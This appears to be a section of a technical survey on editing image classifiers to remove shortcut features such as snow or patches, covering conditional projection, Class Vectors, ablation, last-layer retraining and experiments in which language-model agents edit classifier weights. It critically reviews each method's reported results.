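A concept can be a shortcut for one class and essential to another. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises horses by the striped hurdles they jump over. Removing the hurdle direction also removes some of the stripe information the network needs to recognise zebras.

As a remedy, they project the activations only when a condition holds. The condition may be that the network has predicted a class known to rely on the shortcut, that a separate detector has found the unwanted object, or both. A doctor could also make the decision after looking at a heat map. The network runs once to check the condition, and if it holds, the later layers run again on the corrected activations.

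They tested this on ISIC2019 with band-aids, skin markings and reflections, three unwanted cues that occur naturally beside benign lesions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on photos free of all three cues and then on a test set with a reflection added to every photo.

| Network and test photos | No correction | Always project | If a linked class is predicted | If a detector finds the cue |
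|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| VGG16, clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 |
| ResNet-18, reflections | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 |
| VGG16, reflections | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflections | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 |

Unconditional projection made classification of clean photos much worse. EfficientNet-B0's F1 score, which here weights all diagnoses equally, fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. That score and the accuracy of 51.5% are what a network would get by giving every photo the most common diagnosis. Making the projection conditional prevents nearly all of this loss.

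It is less certain whether they still correct the shortcut. Using the predicted class as the condition improved all three networks on the photos with reflections. Using the detector instead made ResNet-18 slightly worse than no correction. On VGG16 it recovered only a small part of what unconditional projection did, probably because the detector missed many reflections. A condition that never held would also score perfectly on clean photos, so the results in the upper half of the table mean little without those in the lower half.

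The green box experiment shows the same problem. The researchers added the box to a third of the training pictures of one bird species and labelled those pictures as the other species. VGG16 then correctly classified 27.3% of the test birds that had a box. No form of projection, conditional or unconditional, improved that result, and none improved EfficientNet-B0's either.

With ResNet-18, applying the projection only when a detector fired raised accuracy on birds with a box from 12.1% to 97.0%, while accuracy on clean birds stayed at 97.6%. But applying it to every image made the network assign practically every bird to the first species, and all the test birds with a box belong to that species. The apparent success could therefore mean that the network recognizes the species despite the box, or only that it gives a fixed answer whenever the detector fires.

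A condition also doesn't protect pictures that meet it, as Bareeva and colleagues point out. In the worked example, a perfect snow detector would protect the ambulance on the bare road, but the ambulance in snow would still lose its white paint. In a severe case from their ten-species test, half the training pictures of one species had up to ten irrelevant objects in the background. After correction, EfficientNet-B0 recognised at most 1.5% of that species' test pictures with such objects, down from 97.0%.

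With a detector, subtracting a fixed amount is a serious alternative to projection. In the last column of the first table, subtraction restores the ambulance in snow to exactly (1, 6), because it removes only what snow adds. However, it overcorrects the bus in light snow. This error matters more than projection's if the amount of the concept varies more than the other things that lie along its direction.

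### Class Vectors

Kim and Do build their edits from such fixed shifts. For a class $c$, the Class Vector is the change in its average features during fine-tuning:

$$\kappa_c = \text{mean of } f_{\text{after}}(x) - \text{mean of } f_{\text{before}}(x), \qquad x \text{ in class } c,$$

where $f$ is the output of the backbone. Adding and subtracting these vectors gives an edit vector $e$ for different purposes:

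- To make the network forget class $c$, use $e = -1.5\,\kappa_c$. This takes the class's average back to where it was before fine-tuning and then half as far again in the same direction.
- To turn class 1 into class 2, use $e = \kappa_2 - \kappa_1$.
- To remove snow from fire trucks, use $e = -(\kappa_{\text{fire truck in snow}} - \kappa_{\text{fire truck}})$. The edit against written text has the same form, multiplied by 1.5.

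Kim and Do distinguish their vectors from concept activation vectors, which in their view describe concepts and do not edit them. Anders and colleagues, however, did use concept activation vectors for editing, and in the snow test the two kinds of vector are nearly the same. The ImageNet classifiers in that test had no separate fine-tuning stage, so "before" means a network with its initial, untrained weights. Such a network has learned nothing about snow, so subtracting its averages probably changes little. The result is then close to the difference between the averages for snowy and ordinary fire trucks, which is a pattern vector.

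**Steering** adds $e$ to the features just before the head, for pictures that pass a gate:

$$f \;\to\; f + e \quad \text{if} \quad \cos(f, m_c) > \gamma,$$

where $m_c$ is the average of class $c$ after fine-tuning and the threshold $\gamma$ is normally 0.5. The gate looks for the class, whereas the detector of Bareeva and colleagues looks for the unwanted concept. In the snow edit, a fire truck on a dry road can pass it as well and lose snow that it never had, like the bus in the first row of the worked example. A snowy fire truck that looks too little like the average one gets no correction.

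**Mapping** puts the shift into the weights. The software averages the features of a few reference pictures of class $c$, adds $e$, and takes the result as a target. It then trains a small part of the backbone's last layer until pictures of class $c$ produce the target:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{x \text{ in class } c} \big\| f(x;\theta) - (\bar f_c + e)\big\|^2.$$

The simplest edits need one reference picture and less than 1.5 seconds of training. All the training pictures of a class get the same target, which for snowy fire trucks is a typical fire truck. The formula contains no label, but the target carries almost the same information as a label would, so the mapped edit is close to an output edit by the definitions used here.

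### Why other classes might be safe

The training in the mapping step includes no pictures of other classes, so nothing in it protects them. Kim and Do argue that the geometry of the features does. Their theorem has three assumptions:

1. Before fine-tuning, all classes have nearly the same average features.
2. After fine-tuning, the $k$ class averages are $\mu + u_c$, where the $u_c$ have equal lengths, stand at equal angles to one another and add up to zero. This is the neural collapse described earlier.
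3. The common centre moves very little compared with the $u_c$.

Under these assumptions, $\kappa_c \approx u_c$. Because the $u_c$ sum to zero, the cosine between any two of them is $-1/(k-1)$, and the cosine between $\kappa_c$ and another class's average is no larger in magnitude. The magnitude $1/(k-1)$ is about 0.02 with 45 classes, which makes the vectors nearly perpendicular, and 0.11 with ten. With two classes, the vectors point in opposite directions and the protection disappears.

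Measurements on five datasets with a vision transformer gave cosines of −0.02 to −0.10 between the centred class averages, almost exactly as predicted. The first assumption is less well supported. The averages before fine-tuning had cosines near 1, but they cannot have been the same, since the network already classified more than half of the aerial photographs in one dataset correctly. The argument requires those differences to be small compared with the changes from fine-tuning.

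Even if all three assumptions hold, the theorem covers only part of what the method does. It concerns whole classes, while the snow vector is a difference within a class, which a complete collapse would reduce to zero. A right angle also doesn't make it safe to add a class. Subtracting $\kappa_1$ from every picture mainly lowers the logit of class 1, but adding $\kappa_2$ raises the logit of class 2 for every picture, which the gate has to prevent. In the mapped version, pictures of all classes pass through the changed weights.

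A second theorem is meant to explain why one vector per class is enough. It states that features change more linearly between the original and fine-tuned weights than between two separately fine-tuned networks. The proof shows only that the upper bound on the deviation from linearity is smaller, so the deviation itself may not be. Kim and Do's experiments support the claim better. When they gradually moved one class towards another, the predictions switched from the first to the second around halfway, without passing through a third class.

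### Making a network forget a class

Kim and Do tested forgetting on five datasets, with each of the first five classes as the one to forget in turn. They used CLIP's ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on the class to forget, which should be low, then on all other classes, which should stay high.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Land use from satellites | Traffic signs | Aerial scenes | Textures |
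|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 99.9 / 99.8 | 99.9 / 99.8 | 99.6 / 99.2 | 99.3 / 96.8 | 73.5 / 82.3 |
| Steering | 0.0 / 99.7 | 0.0 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 98.6 | 28.2 / 94.6 | 13.5 / 78.1 |
| Mapping | 0.0 / 96.2 | 0.0 / 99.7 | 0.0 / 93.4 | 10.0 / 90.7 | 15.2 / 72.9 |
| Retraining without the class | 0.1 / 76.4 | 0.0 / 85.7 | 41.8 / 57.5 | 33.9 / 75.0 | 14.5 / 55.5 |
| Training to get the class wrong | 0.0 / 43.4 | 0.0 / 11.6 | 0.0 / 15.6 | 0.0 / 2.5 | 0.0 / 13.6 |

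Both forms of the edit clearly beat the alternatives, although the two training methods had very little data and few adjustable weights. Results varied widely between classes in the harder datasets. The 28.2% for aerial scenes has a standard deviation of 26.1 points, so steering removed some classes completely and left others half intact.

Side effects were worse on other transformers. On ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, the mapped edit lowered accuracy on the remaining aerial scenes from 96.1% to 65.4%, and on the remaining textures from 79.6% to 66.3%. These losses are hard to reconcile with the claim that editing one class does not affect the others. The convolutional networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 did better in a smaller test with a single digit. After mapping, they never recognised that digit and still classified more than 99% of the other digits correctly.

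The comparison omits the simplest way to stop a network from predicting a class, which is to delete that class's row from the head. This requires no data and guarantees 0% accuracy on the class. Class Vectors would have to offer something more, such as changing what can be inferred about the class from the features, and accuracy does not measure that.

### Snow and written text

Kim and Do reused photos collected by Santurkar and colleagues for the snow and text tests. For snow, the mapped edit used five of the 20 pictures in each class. Their main baseline, DirMatch, trains the network to give each altered picture the features of the clean class without using a Class Vector. They present DirMatch as the earlier method, but it lacks that method's rank-one restriction. The numbers are average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across classes.

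| Method, snow | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 55.2 ± 24.6 | 53.4 ± 29.9 | 60.2 ± 22.5 |
| Retraining on the class | 55.8 ± 48.4 | 55.8 ± 48.5 | 75.3 ± 15.5 |
| Random vector | 26.2 ± 23.0 | 16.2 ± 22.7 | 49.7 ± 26.1 |
| DirMatch | 72.0 ± 22.8 | 73.9 ± 23.5 | 74.6 ± 16.4 |
| Steering | 69.7 ± 2.6 | 72.2 ± 3.8 | 71.3 ± 3.2 |
| Mapping | 72.7 ± 21.4 | 76.2 ± 21.2 | 78.3 ± 16.9 |

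The gain over the unedited network is substantial, and the poor result for a random vector shows that the direction matters. The lead over DirMatch is not convincing. On ViT-B/16 it is 0.7 points, which is less than one picture out of the 105 left for testing. With seven classes and a standard deviation of about 21 points, the average has a standard error of about 8 points.

The small spreads for steering are odd. If they measure variation across classes, then seven classes that started with very different accuracies all ended at almost the same accuracy, without any further training. They may instead measure variation between runs.

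For the text test, Kim and Do expanded the set for each of the six objects to 15 pictures by typing words on the pictures, rotating them, cropping them and changing their colours. The test pictures therefore closely resemble the four used for mapping.

| Method, written text | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures, before the edit | 75.0 ± 38.2 | 100 ± 0.0 | 100 ± 0.0 |
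| Pictures with text, before the edit | 48.9 ± 38.2 | 76.7 ± 33.1 | 38.9 ± 19.4 |
| Retraining on the class | 80.0 ± 34.2 | 66.7 ± 47.1 | 98.8 ± 2.5 |
| DirMatch | 97.7 ± 3.1 | 91.1 ± 8.3 | 87.8 ± 13.0 |
| Steering | 88.9 ± 22.0 | 98.9 ± 2.5 | 93.3 ± 7.7 |
| Mapping | 98.9 ± 2.5 | 99.0 ± 2.5 | 93.3 ± 6.7 |

On ViT-B/16, the edited network scored higher on pictures with text (98.9%) than the original did on clean pictures (75.0%). Removing the influence of text could at best restore the clean result, so the extra 24 points most likely come from training on a target that represents the right class. On the largest network, ordinary retraining did better than either kind of Class Vector edit.

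Because each edit targets a single class, these tests do not measure whether it affects other classes. The snow test contains only snowy scenes, so it would not detect if the edit made the classifier worse at recognizing fire trucks on dry roads.

An attacker can use the same arithmetic. Kim and Do adjusted the pixels of a small patch until the patch's features matched $1.5(\kappa_2 - \kappa_1)$. When the patch covered 0.8% of a picture, ViT-B/32 mistook class 1 for class 2 in 99.8% of cases, averaged over three datasets. The attack did not change the network's weights.

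### Switching off named units and attention heads

Ablation switches off whole parts of the network and does not require estimating a direction. Setting a single unit to zero is a projection along one coordinate axis, with zero as the reference value. The difficulty is choosing the units. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) generated a short description of each unit from the image regions that activated it most. They trained a classifier on pictures with class names printed on them, then switched off units whose descriptions mentioned text. This made the classifier more accurate on pictures with misleading words.

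*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) does something similar with attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step that each combine information in their own way. CLIP's final image vector is a sum that includes one term per head, so one can describe a head by finding phrases that match its term. Removing the contributions of heads that respond mainly to places made CLIP rely less on the background when distinguishing waterbirds from landbirds. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) continue this line of work by suppressing CLIP's text circuits, and they find the relevant parts without labelled examples.

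Ablation can also remove information the classifier needs, and it is less selective than projection. Projection removes one direction, which the unwanted concept may share with something useful, such as an ambulance's white paint. Switching off an attention head removes everything the head contributes, for every image. Ablation therefore works well only if the network keeps the unwanted concept in a few parts that do little else.

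## Editing only the final layer

Projection and ablation keep a concept from reaching the head. That is unnecessary if the backbone already represents the object well and the head merely gives the background too much weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that many classifiers that rely on shortcuts have this problem, including some whose predictions seem not to depend on the object at all. They keep the backbone fixed and train a new head.

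### A new head from balanced pictures

Their main test uses Waterbirds, where 95% of the birds in the training set appear in front of their usual background. There are four combinations of bird and background, which researchers call groups, and the smallest has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. The method, Deep Feature Reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way. Here it is a ResNet-50 that starts from ImageNet weights.
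2. From a separate labelled set, take all the pictures of the smallest group and equally many from each of the others. The background then no longer predicts the bird.
3. Discard the head and train a new one on the features of the balanced pictures. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights sets many of them to exactly zero.
4. Repeat this with ten random balanced sets and average the ten heads.

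The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the percentage of pictures the network classifies correctly in the group it handles worst. They also used CelebA, where the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond. Blond men make up 1% of the training pictures.

| Dataset | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head | Average, old head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
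| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |

The average falls because it weights each group by its share of the training pictures, and the shortcut gives the right answer on most of those. On future pictures that resemble the training set, the network would lose about four points of accuracy. Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst groups, reached 91.4% and 88.9% accuracy on those groups. It requires a group label for every training picture, whereas retraining the head requires labels only for the separate set.

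By the definitions used here, the new head is an output edit, because it learns from class labels. The owner's knowledge of the concept enters only through the choice of pictures, and a small calculation shows how much that choice can do. Let $y$ be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, with equally many of each. The bird feature $c$ equals $y$ plus noise with variance 1. The background feature $s$ has no noise and is 1 for water and −1 for land. If $\rho$ is the correlation between background and class, the least-squares fit of $w_c c + w_s s$ to $y$ has the weights

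$$w_c = \frac{1-\rho^2}{2-\rho^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{\rho}{2-\rho^2}.$$

When 95% of the birds have their usual background, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the weights are 0.16 for the bird and 0.76 for the background. A typical waterbird on land has $c = 1$ and $s = -1$, so it scores −0.60 and the head classifies it as a landbird. With balanced pictures, the features are the same, but $\rho$ is 0 and the weights are 0.5 and 0, so the same bird scores 0.5.

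### Were the right features already there?

Kirichenko and colleagues infer that ordinary training had taught the backbone to recognise the birds, although the head made poor use of this. To check, they trained networks on four versions of the data and tested each on birds against scenery and against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training pictures | Tested with scenery | Tested on grey |
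|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Usual background for 95% of birds | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Usual background for all birds | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey background only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The third network was trained only on images of birds in front of matching backgrounds. It misclassifies most birds in its worst group when the images include scenery, but when the background is plain grey, it scores within 1.5 points of the network trained on grey backgrounds.

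Testing on grey backgrounds could make a network look better than it is if scenery suppressed its bird features, as snow suppressed the wheel unit in an earlier example. This does not seem to happen on Waterbirds, where the logits for a picture are close to the sum of those for the bird alone and the background alone.

The ImageNet weights are a bigger complication, because ImageNet includes dozens of kinds of bird and the network may have learned its bird features before the Waterbirds training. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained small ResNets from scratch on pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder that determined the class: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top digit matched the class in every training picture, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new head trained on balanced pictures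 still reached high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. When the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of the pictures, the new head did nearly as well as a network trained without the top digit, in all three versions. So a backbone can fail to learn the features it needs, but in these tests that happened only when the shortcut was perfect and much easier than the real task.

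Retraining the head did much less to reduce ImageNet classifiers' reliance on texture. When an object's shape suggests one class and its surface another, an ordinary ResNet-50 follows the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Training a new head on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points. Training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points. The old backbone evidently carried some information about shape, but far less than one trained on those pictures could.

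### The dispute over whether the head is enough

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) obtained a similar gain on Waterbirds and then tried the method on photos of skin lesions. Coloured patches appear beside 46% of the benign lesions in the training set and none of the malignant ones. The researchers pasted patches onto photos of malignant lesions for the balanced set and the test set.

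| Test photos | Accuracy with old head | Accuracy with new head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the network is still susceptible to shortcuts after retraining, citing the 17-point drop in accuracy on benign lesions without a patch. The patches may have little to do with this drop. With the old head, pasting in a patch did not change accuracy on malignant lesions, so patches cannot explain why the network missed a third of them. A simpler explanation is that only 12% of the training photos show malignant lesions. The new head learned from equal numbers of malignant and benign photos, which would make it predict "malignant" more often for both kinds of lesion.

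The last row is stranger because accuracy on malignant photos is 13 points higher with an added patch than without one. If the new head still associated patches with benign lesions, adding a patch should lower accuracy. The balanced set contained 60 malignant photos with pasted patches, so the head may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones, which would be a new shortcut introduced by the repair.

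Le and colleagues have better evidence from individual features. The new head gave zero weight to 65% of the features on Waterbirds and 96% on the skin photos. It rightly discarded some features that responded to patches or to the edges of the picture. But some features that kept a large weight responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A head can correct for such a feature only by subtracting another feature that measures the patch separately. The evidence is a few heat maps, whose accuracy Le and colleagues question, and it does not show how many errors the mixed features cause.

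Earlier experiments found that retraining the head helps even when the second set of pictures is as unbalanced as the first, which the least-squares example cannot explain. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected neural collapse, in which each class's features gather around one average, but found no strong sign of it on Waterbirds, CelebA or two text datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Separate features for things like snow can therefore survive to the last layer.

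They then varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the common ones, separately for the original training and for the retraining. Retraining the head clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the retraining images were better balanced than the original training images, and it lowered accuracy when they were worse balanced. A head retrained at a given balance did about as well as a whole network trained at that balance. On Waterbirds, the two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 across balances.

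Backbones from unbalanced training served almost as well as those from balanced training, which supports the claim that the backbone needs no edit. The result also means that the improvement comes from the balanced pictures, so an owner without them should expect little from a new head. Hill and colleagues argue that methods that seem to work without group labels balance the groups indirectly. One such method weights each picture by $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Pictures the network gets wrong count most, and many come from rare groups.

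In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) test a method that doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is. Training with a penalty on squared weights favours features that vary a lot. If the snow feature varies five times as much as the feature for a snowplow's blade, it needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same effect on a logit, so its penalty is 25 times smaller. They whiten the features, rescaling and recombining them so that they all vary equally and are uncorrelated, and then train the head on the result. They report that this improved robustness on standard benchmarks.

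Whitening removes the advantage of large features but not that of reliable ones. It would not change the predictions in the least-squares example, because rescaling the features does not affect the predictions of an unpenalised least-squares fit. The background gets the larger weight there because it tracks the class with less noise than the bird feature does. The head needs either balanced pictures or a person to label the background as the wrong feature before it can learn not to use it.

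### Classifiers edited by language models

All these researchers decided in advance to change only the head. Ropinski and Kranz left that choice to the five language models that edited their classifiers. They used ResNets and vision transformers and made three kinds of request:

- Move a concept to another class. The concept was a bird species in Waterbirds or one of the 100 kinds of object in CIFAR-100, which the network sorts into 20 broad classes.
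- Stop the network from confusing one class with another, in CIFAR-100 or in Entity-30, a part of ImageNet with 30 broad classes.
- Correct misclassified sketches of one class in PACS, a dataset that mixes photos with paintings, cartoons and sketches.

A request to move a concept came with five labelled pictures, and the other two kinds of request came with eight. The language model never saw the pictures. It could look up predictions, activations and weights, and overwrite weights, but it had no access to gradients. It could run the network 20 times, read weights 30 times (up to 512 at a time), and make eight edits.

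The researchers scored each edit on new pictures:

$$\text{net score} = \text{success} - \text{side effect}.$$

When the request is to move a concept to a new class, success is the share of that concept's pictures that receive that class, and the side effect is the share of all other pictures whose prediction changes. For the two kinds of correction, success is the share of targeted errors that the edit fixes, and the side effect is the share of previously correct predictions outside the target group that become wrong.

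The score makes side effects look small because its two shares refer to groups of very different sizes. When Opus moved CIFAR-100 concepts in an ordinary ResNet-18, its average success was 0.71 and its average side effect was 0.035, for a respectable net score of 0.68. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test pictures, 100 of each kind of object, so on the full set those figures correspond to 71 pictures moved as requested and about 350 others changed by accident.

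Astra and Opus almost always chose to edit the head, and Opus's changes to it were nearly rank-one. In every combination of task and network, the best rank-one approximation typically captured more than 99% of the change, measured by squared size. Opus usually altered only the rows for the old and wanted classes, and only 2% to 8% of the features in those rows. It tended to pick the features that differed most between the labelled and reference pictures. Astra spread its changes more widely, over an average of 206 of the 512 features in ResNet-18 and 638 of the 768 in the vision transformer.

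Overall accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points on average, but the loss varied by request. With ordinary networks, Opus lost at most one point when it corrected a confusion, but three to five when it moved a concept or corrected sketches. A little of the loss from moving a concept is an artefact of measuring accuracy against the old labels.

### Edit-Ready Training

In Edit-Ready Training, Ropinski and Kranz rehearse edits while they train a network. Each step uses four pictures of a concept to calculate a temporary head that moves the concept from class $y$ to class $t$. The loss includes one penalty if this head misclassifies four other pictures of the concept, and another if it changes the predictions for unrelated pictures. Training adjusts all the weights, including those in the backbone, to lower this loss, and discards the temporary head.

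The temporary head is

$$W' = W_0 + \beta\,(e_t - e_y)\,d^\top,$$

where $e_t$ and $e_y$ select the rows of the wanted class and the old one. Two rules for choosing $d$ and $W_0$ imitate the edits that Opus made in a pilot study. Both use the difference between $\mu_S$, the average features of the labelled pictures, and $\mu_R$, the average for the reference pictures.

- The direction rule is the one from the earlier bus example, which first deletes $d$, the difference scaled to length 1, from every row of the head.
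- The top-8 rule sets $d$ to 1 for the eight features with the largest difference and to 0 for all others. It deletes nothing, so $W_0 = W$, and changes only 16 weights.

Under both rules, the step size is just large enough to put the wanted class ahead by 1 on average:

$$\beta = \frac{m_S + 1}{2\,\mu_S \cdot d}.$$

Here $m_S$ is the old class's average lead under $W_0$, and the method keeps $\beta$ between 0 and 10.

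The two rules can have different side effects. In the earlier example, the head's features are bus shape, truck shape and snow, and its rows are (3, 0, 0) for "bus", (0, 3, 0) for "truck" and (1, 1, 4) for "snowplow". The labelled picture is a bus on snow, and the reference is the same bus on a dry road. With only three features, the top-8 rule becomes a top-1 rule, which picks snow. On the labelled picture, "snowplow" leads "bus" by 5 to 3, so $\beta = (2+1)/2 = 1.5$. The "bus" row becomes (3, 0, 1.5) and the "snowplow" row (1, 1, 2.5). The bus on snow now scores 4.5 for "bus" and 3.5 for "snowplow". A real snowplow keeps its label by 3.5 to 3, but a truck on snow is still mislabelled, with 3.5 for "snowplow" and 3 for "truck". The direction rule corrected the truck but mislabelled the snowplow.

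The table shows the mean net score over nine combinations of task, dataset and network. Label smoothing trains the network to output less extreme probabilities. Editable Neural Networks, an older method, also rehearses edits, but makes them with gradient descent steps.

| Training method | Edited by GPT-6 Astra | Edited by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Label smoothing | 0.63 | 0.65 |
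| Editable Neural Networks | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Edit-Ready Training | 0.74 | 0.72 |

For these nine combinations, the gain over ordinary training is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead over Editable Neural Networks may be. Most of the gain comes from the cases that were hardest to edit. For confusions in Entity-30, the score rose from 0.46 to 0.79 with Astra and from 0.44 to 0.74 with Opus. Where ordinary networks were already easy to edit, the training made little difference. It also did not reliably help any of the three weaker language models.

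With Edit-Ready Training, Opus's success averaged over the nine combinations rose from 64% to 78%, but its side effects also rose, from 4.3% to 5.7%. The training made the requested change easier to achieve without making it more selective, so the higher scores do not come from fewer side effects. On these figures, it would not help an owner who mainly wants to protect the rest of the classifier's behaviour.

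### Why the agents chose the head

Astra made 291 of its 292 edits to the head, but this doesn't show that the head is the best place to edit a classifier, because the experiment made it the convenient choice. One of the tools lists how much each of the last features contributes to one class's lead over another, which comes close to specifying how to change the head. The agents had no such tool for earlier layers. A single edit could change up to 65,536 weights, enough to rewrite the whole head of any network in the study but less than 3% of the last convolution in ResNet-18. Once an agent has the features, it can also calculate the effect of a head edit by multiplication, whereas for a backbone edit it has to run the network and use up one of its 20 chances.

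Editing only the head also suits the requests. Each one specifies a class for certain pictures, and moving a bird species to another class naturally means changing how the head uses existing features. No request involved a concept that affects many classes, such as snow, for which fine-tuning on one class's labels usually caused new errors in the others.

Most importantly, Ropinski and Kranz did not have agents carry out the same requests in the backbone alone, so the head edits have no comparison. Opus edited the backbone most often when moving bird species in an ordinary ResNet-18, one of the hardest cases, where it did so in five of eight edits. Even then, it stayed close to the head, shifting thresholds just before the last ReLU. When the researchers added this kind of edit to the rehearsals, Opus scored 0.61 on the resulting network and 0.73 on the usual one. With only eight edits on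 each network, that difference could be due to chance.

The same language model does edit earlier layers when the fault lies there. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) damaged vision models with faults that can occur when software moves a model to a new system, such as flipped filters, exchanged blocks or inverted input colours. Opus 5.5 agents repaired 123 of 162 damaged models, recovering at least 80% of the lost score, and left all 21 undamaged ones alone. In most rounds, the agents were not told whether anything was wrong. Many of the faults were inside the backbone. Convolutional networks with batch normalisation store the mean and variance of each layer's activations from training, so an agent could look for the first layer where the current values differed from the stored ones. In an object detector whose stored values had been reset, retraining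 only the last layer recovered none of the lost score, while the agents recovered 59% to 72%. But most of these faults have an exact inverse, such as flipping the filters back, and a script that Li and colleagues wrote afterwards, knowing the types of fault, repaired 30 of 48 models, compared with the agents' 33. A shortcut learned from data has no such inverse, and the stored values would not reveal it, because the network already relied on snow during training.

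## What edits show about what a classifier depends on

An owner who suspects that her classifier has learned a shortcut has to experiment. She can change the snow, in the picture or inside the network, and see whether the prediction changes too. If "snowplow" becomes "bus" when the snow goes, she may conclude that the network depended on snow. Her conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The edit changes only the snow feature.
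2. The later layers can handle the edited activations, because these resemble the activations of ordinary pictures.
3. No other feature takes over when the snow feature is gone.

An edit that also removes white paint, or that produces activations unlike any in training, can change the prediction for reasons unrelated to snow, leading the owner to overestimate how much the classifier depends on snow. She underestimates it if another feature can substitute for the one she removed. Suppose a network's evidence for "church" is the larger of two features, "tower" and "stained glass", and both equal 1 in a typical photo. Setting either feature to 0 leaves the evidence at 1, so testing them one at a time would suggest that the network uses neither, even though setting both to 0 removes all the evidence.

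A substitute makes the test misleading if the owner wants to know whether the tower feature contributes to predictions now, because the prediction can survive the edit even when the feature does contribute. If she wants to know whether the classifier will fail on churches without towers, a surviving prediction answers her question.

### Changing one concept in the picture

Restyled pictures can show what a classifier depends on, as well as test edits to it. Santurkar and colleagues restyled one concept at a time in the ordinary test pictures and recorded how much accuracy fell in each class. When they restyled grass, VGG16's accuracy on "croquet ball" fell by 25%, while its accuracy on "collie" did not change. The ImageNet classifiers also relied on things that often appear with the object, including dresses for "groom", roads for "racing car", and people for "tench", a fish that anglers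 often hold up in photographs.

Two networks trained on the same pictures can differ widely in what they depend on. Restyling trees lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on "three-toed sloth" by more than 30% and VGG16's by less than 5%. Their accuracies on the ordinary test set are only about two points apart, so this difference can't be inferred from overall accuracy.

The probe needs no new labels or access to the classifier's internals, and it takes less than eight hours per style on one graphics processor. But the segmentation network makes mistakes in marking which pixels are grass. If it misses some grass, the test understates the classifier's dependence on grass. If it includes the edge of the croquet ball, the repainting damages the ball as well. The risk of including extra pixels is probably greater for the LVIS concepts, because Santurkar and colleagues used a probability threshold of only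 0.15 for them, compared with 0.80 for the COCO concepts. They also counted a concept as present if it covered just 100 pixels, or 0.2% of an ImageNet picture, so pictures with very little grass pull the average drop towards zero.

The results also depended on the new style. Across concepts, the networks were more sensitive to graffiti and autumn colours than to wood or metal. Making plants "floral" lowered accuracy on "damselfly" by 15% more than making them "snowy". If the harm came only from losing the original texture, any replacement should have done about equal harm. Some of the harm must come from the new style itself, either because it adds something, such as evidence for another class, or because it looks strange, as with Alcorn and colleagues' upside-down school bus. Santurkar and colleagues averaged over 14 styles, which makes the result less dependent on any one style but does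 not remove the harm they add in common.

Comparisons between classes or networks help more. The collie pictures show that repainted grass does not confuse VGG16 in general, although a collie usually fills more of the picture than a croquet ball, so a badly drawn edge should affect it less. The sloth result is stronger evidence because both networks were tested on the same pictures, with the same segmentation errors. ResNet-50 may still be more easily disturbed by repainted leaves, whatever animal is in the picture. Repainting leaves in the style of other leaves would test this.

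Each class also has only 50 test pictures, so a 25% drop on "croquet ball" means at most 12 or 13 pictures for any one style. Testing more styles adds measurements, but on the same pictures.

### Switching off parts of the network

Restyling cannot show which part of the network responds to the grass. To find out, one could switch off each filter in turn, but substitutes would hide many of the effects. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, switch off many parts at once and estimate statistically what each one contributes. Their method, COAR, works as follows for a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters:

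1. Choose a random 5% of the filters and set their weights to zero.
2. Record the margin for a picture, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. A positive margin means a correct prediction.
3. Repeat this with 100,000 random sets of filters.
4. Use least squares to find one number $w_i$ per filter, and a constant $b$, so that

$$\text{margin} \approx b + \sum_{i \text{ still on}} w_i.$$

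A positive $w_i$ means that filter $i$ helps the network classify this picture correctly. For a vision transformer, the method uses rows of the weight matrices instead of filters, which gives 82,944 parts.

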